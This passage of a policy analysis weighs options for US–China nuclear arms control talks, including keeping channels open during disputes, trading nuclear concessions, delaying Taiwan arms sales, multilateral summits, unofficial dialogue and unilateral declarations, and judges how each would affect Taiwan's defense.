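Compartmentalization, which means keeping talks going through other disputes, would harm Taiwan the least, because arms sales would continue. But Beijing would lose an easy way to protest, and Washington, which broke off strategic stability talks with Russia over Ukraine, would have to accept the same rule. Full separation is therefore unlikely. A narrower version might work. Both governments would keep answering incident messages and giving launch notices during any dispute, but Beijing could still cancel generals' visits and port calls. Another possibility is the small measures on AI and nuclear weapons that Perry World House favors, but adding nuclear subjects to the AI talks would make those talks a more attractive target for the next protest.

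A trade of concessions is safest when both sides' concessions concern nuclear forces. For example, the United States could limit its space-based interceptors, and China could give 24 hours' notice of missile tests and explain what its new silos are for. This would give the United States somewhat less protection against other countries' missiles and China somewhat less secrecy.

Trading away arms sales is riskier, even for fewer Chinese exercises around Taiwan, because China could restart the exercises within days and Taiwan could not recover the lost time. The delayed package includes Patriot missiles, an automated command system and a radar for T-Dome, the layered air defense that Taiwan is building. Su Tzu-yun, a military analyst in Taipei quoted by eNCA, says that production, delivery and training all take time, and that Taiwan is "racing against time." The 1982 communiqué is a discouraging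 precedent, since Washington and Beijing still disagree about what Washington promised in it. An American official said in October that the chances of splitting the package had "gone way up." Splitting it might get Taiwan some weapons sooner, but each new notice to Congress would give Beijing another occasion to object.

Talks among several countries would again let Beijing sidestep the condition it set in 2024. Zhang, a researcher at Harvard's Belfer Center, wanted the three leaders in Shenzhen to agree on principles first and have experts start negotiating. Jiang (2026) proposed in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that bilateral dialogues run alongside a larger summit, with new technologies on the agenda of each. But with more governments involved, more can block a result. In May 2026, the NPT review conference ended without an agreed document, even after its chair had cut the draft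 down to the treaty's most basic principles. Taiwan has no seat in any of these meetings, and if Washington delays weapons to protect each new summit, Taiwan could lose as much as it would under an open bargain.

Wu credits unofficial US–China dialogue, which began in the mid-1980s, with training China's arms control specialists and giving officers from its missile force experience in nuclear discussions. In 2019 the Pentagon stopped supporting meetings that included both officials and outside experts, because the official talks had made no progress. Restoring that support would cost little and would not affect Taiwan's defenses. But participants cannot commit their governments, and the 2024 meeting in Shanghai may have left some Chinese experts more pessimistic.

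Either government could also act alone. Wu and Rust both want Washington to acknowledge mutual vulnerability, which means admitting that it could not prevent Chinese nuclear retaliation. Rust, who thinks this vulnerability already exists, also suggests declaring that American nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack. The admission might ease Chinese fears of an American first strike, but Beijing could accept it and offer nothing in return. The declaration would be riskier for Taiwan, because Beijing might conclude that it could invade without risking an American nuclear response.

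China could give every country near a missile's path a full day's notice of a test. American forces would have more time to position their sensors, and Beijing would give away a concession it might otherwise have traded. But the notice would not harm Taiwan, and Beijing could give it without waiting for the political atmosphere to improve.
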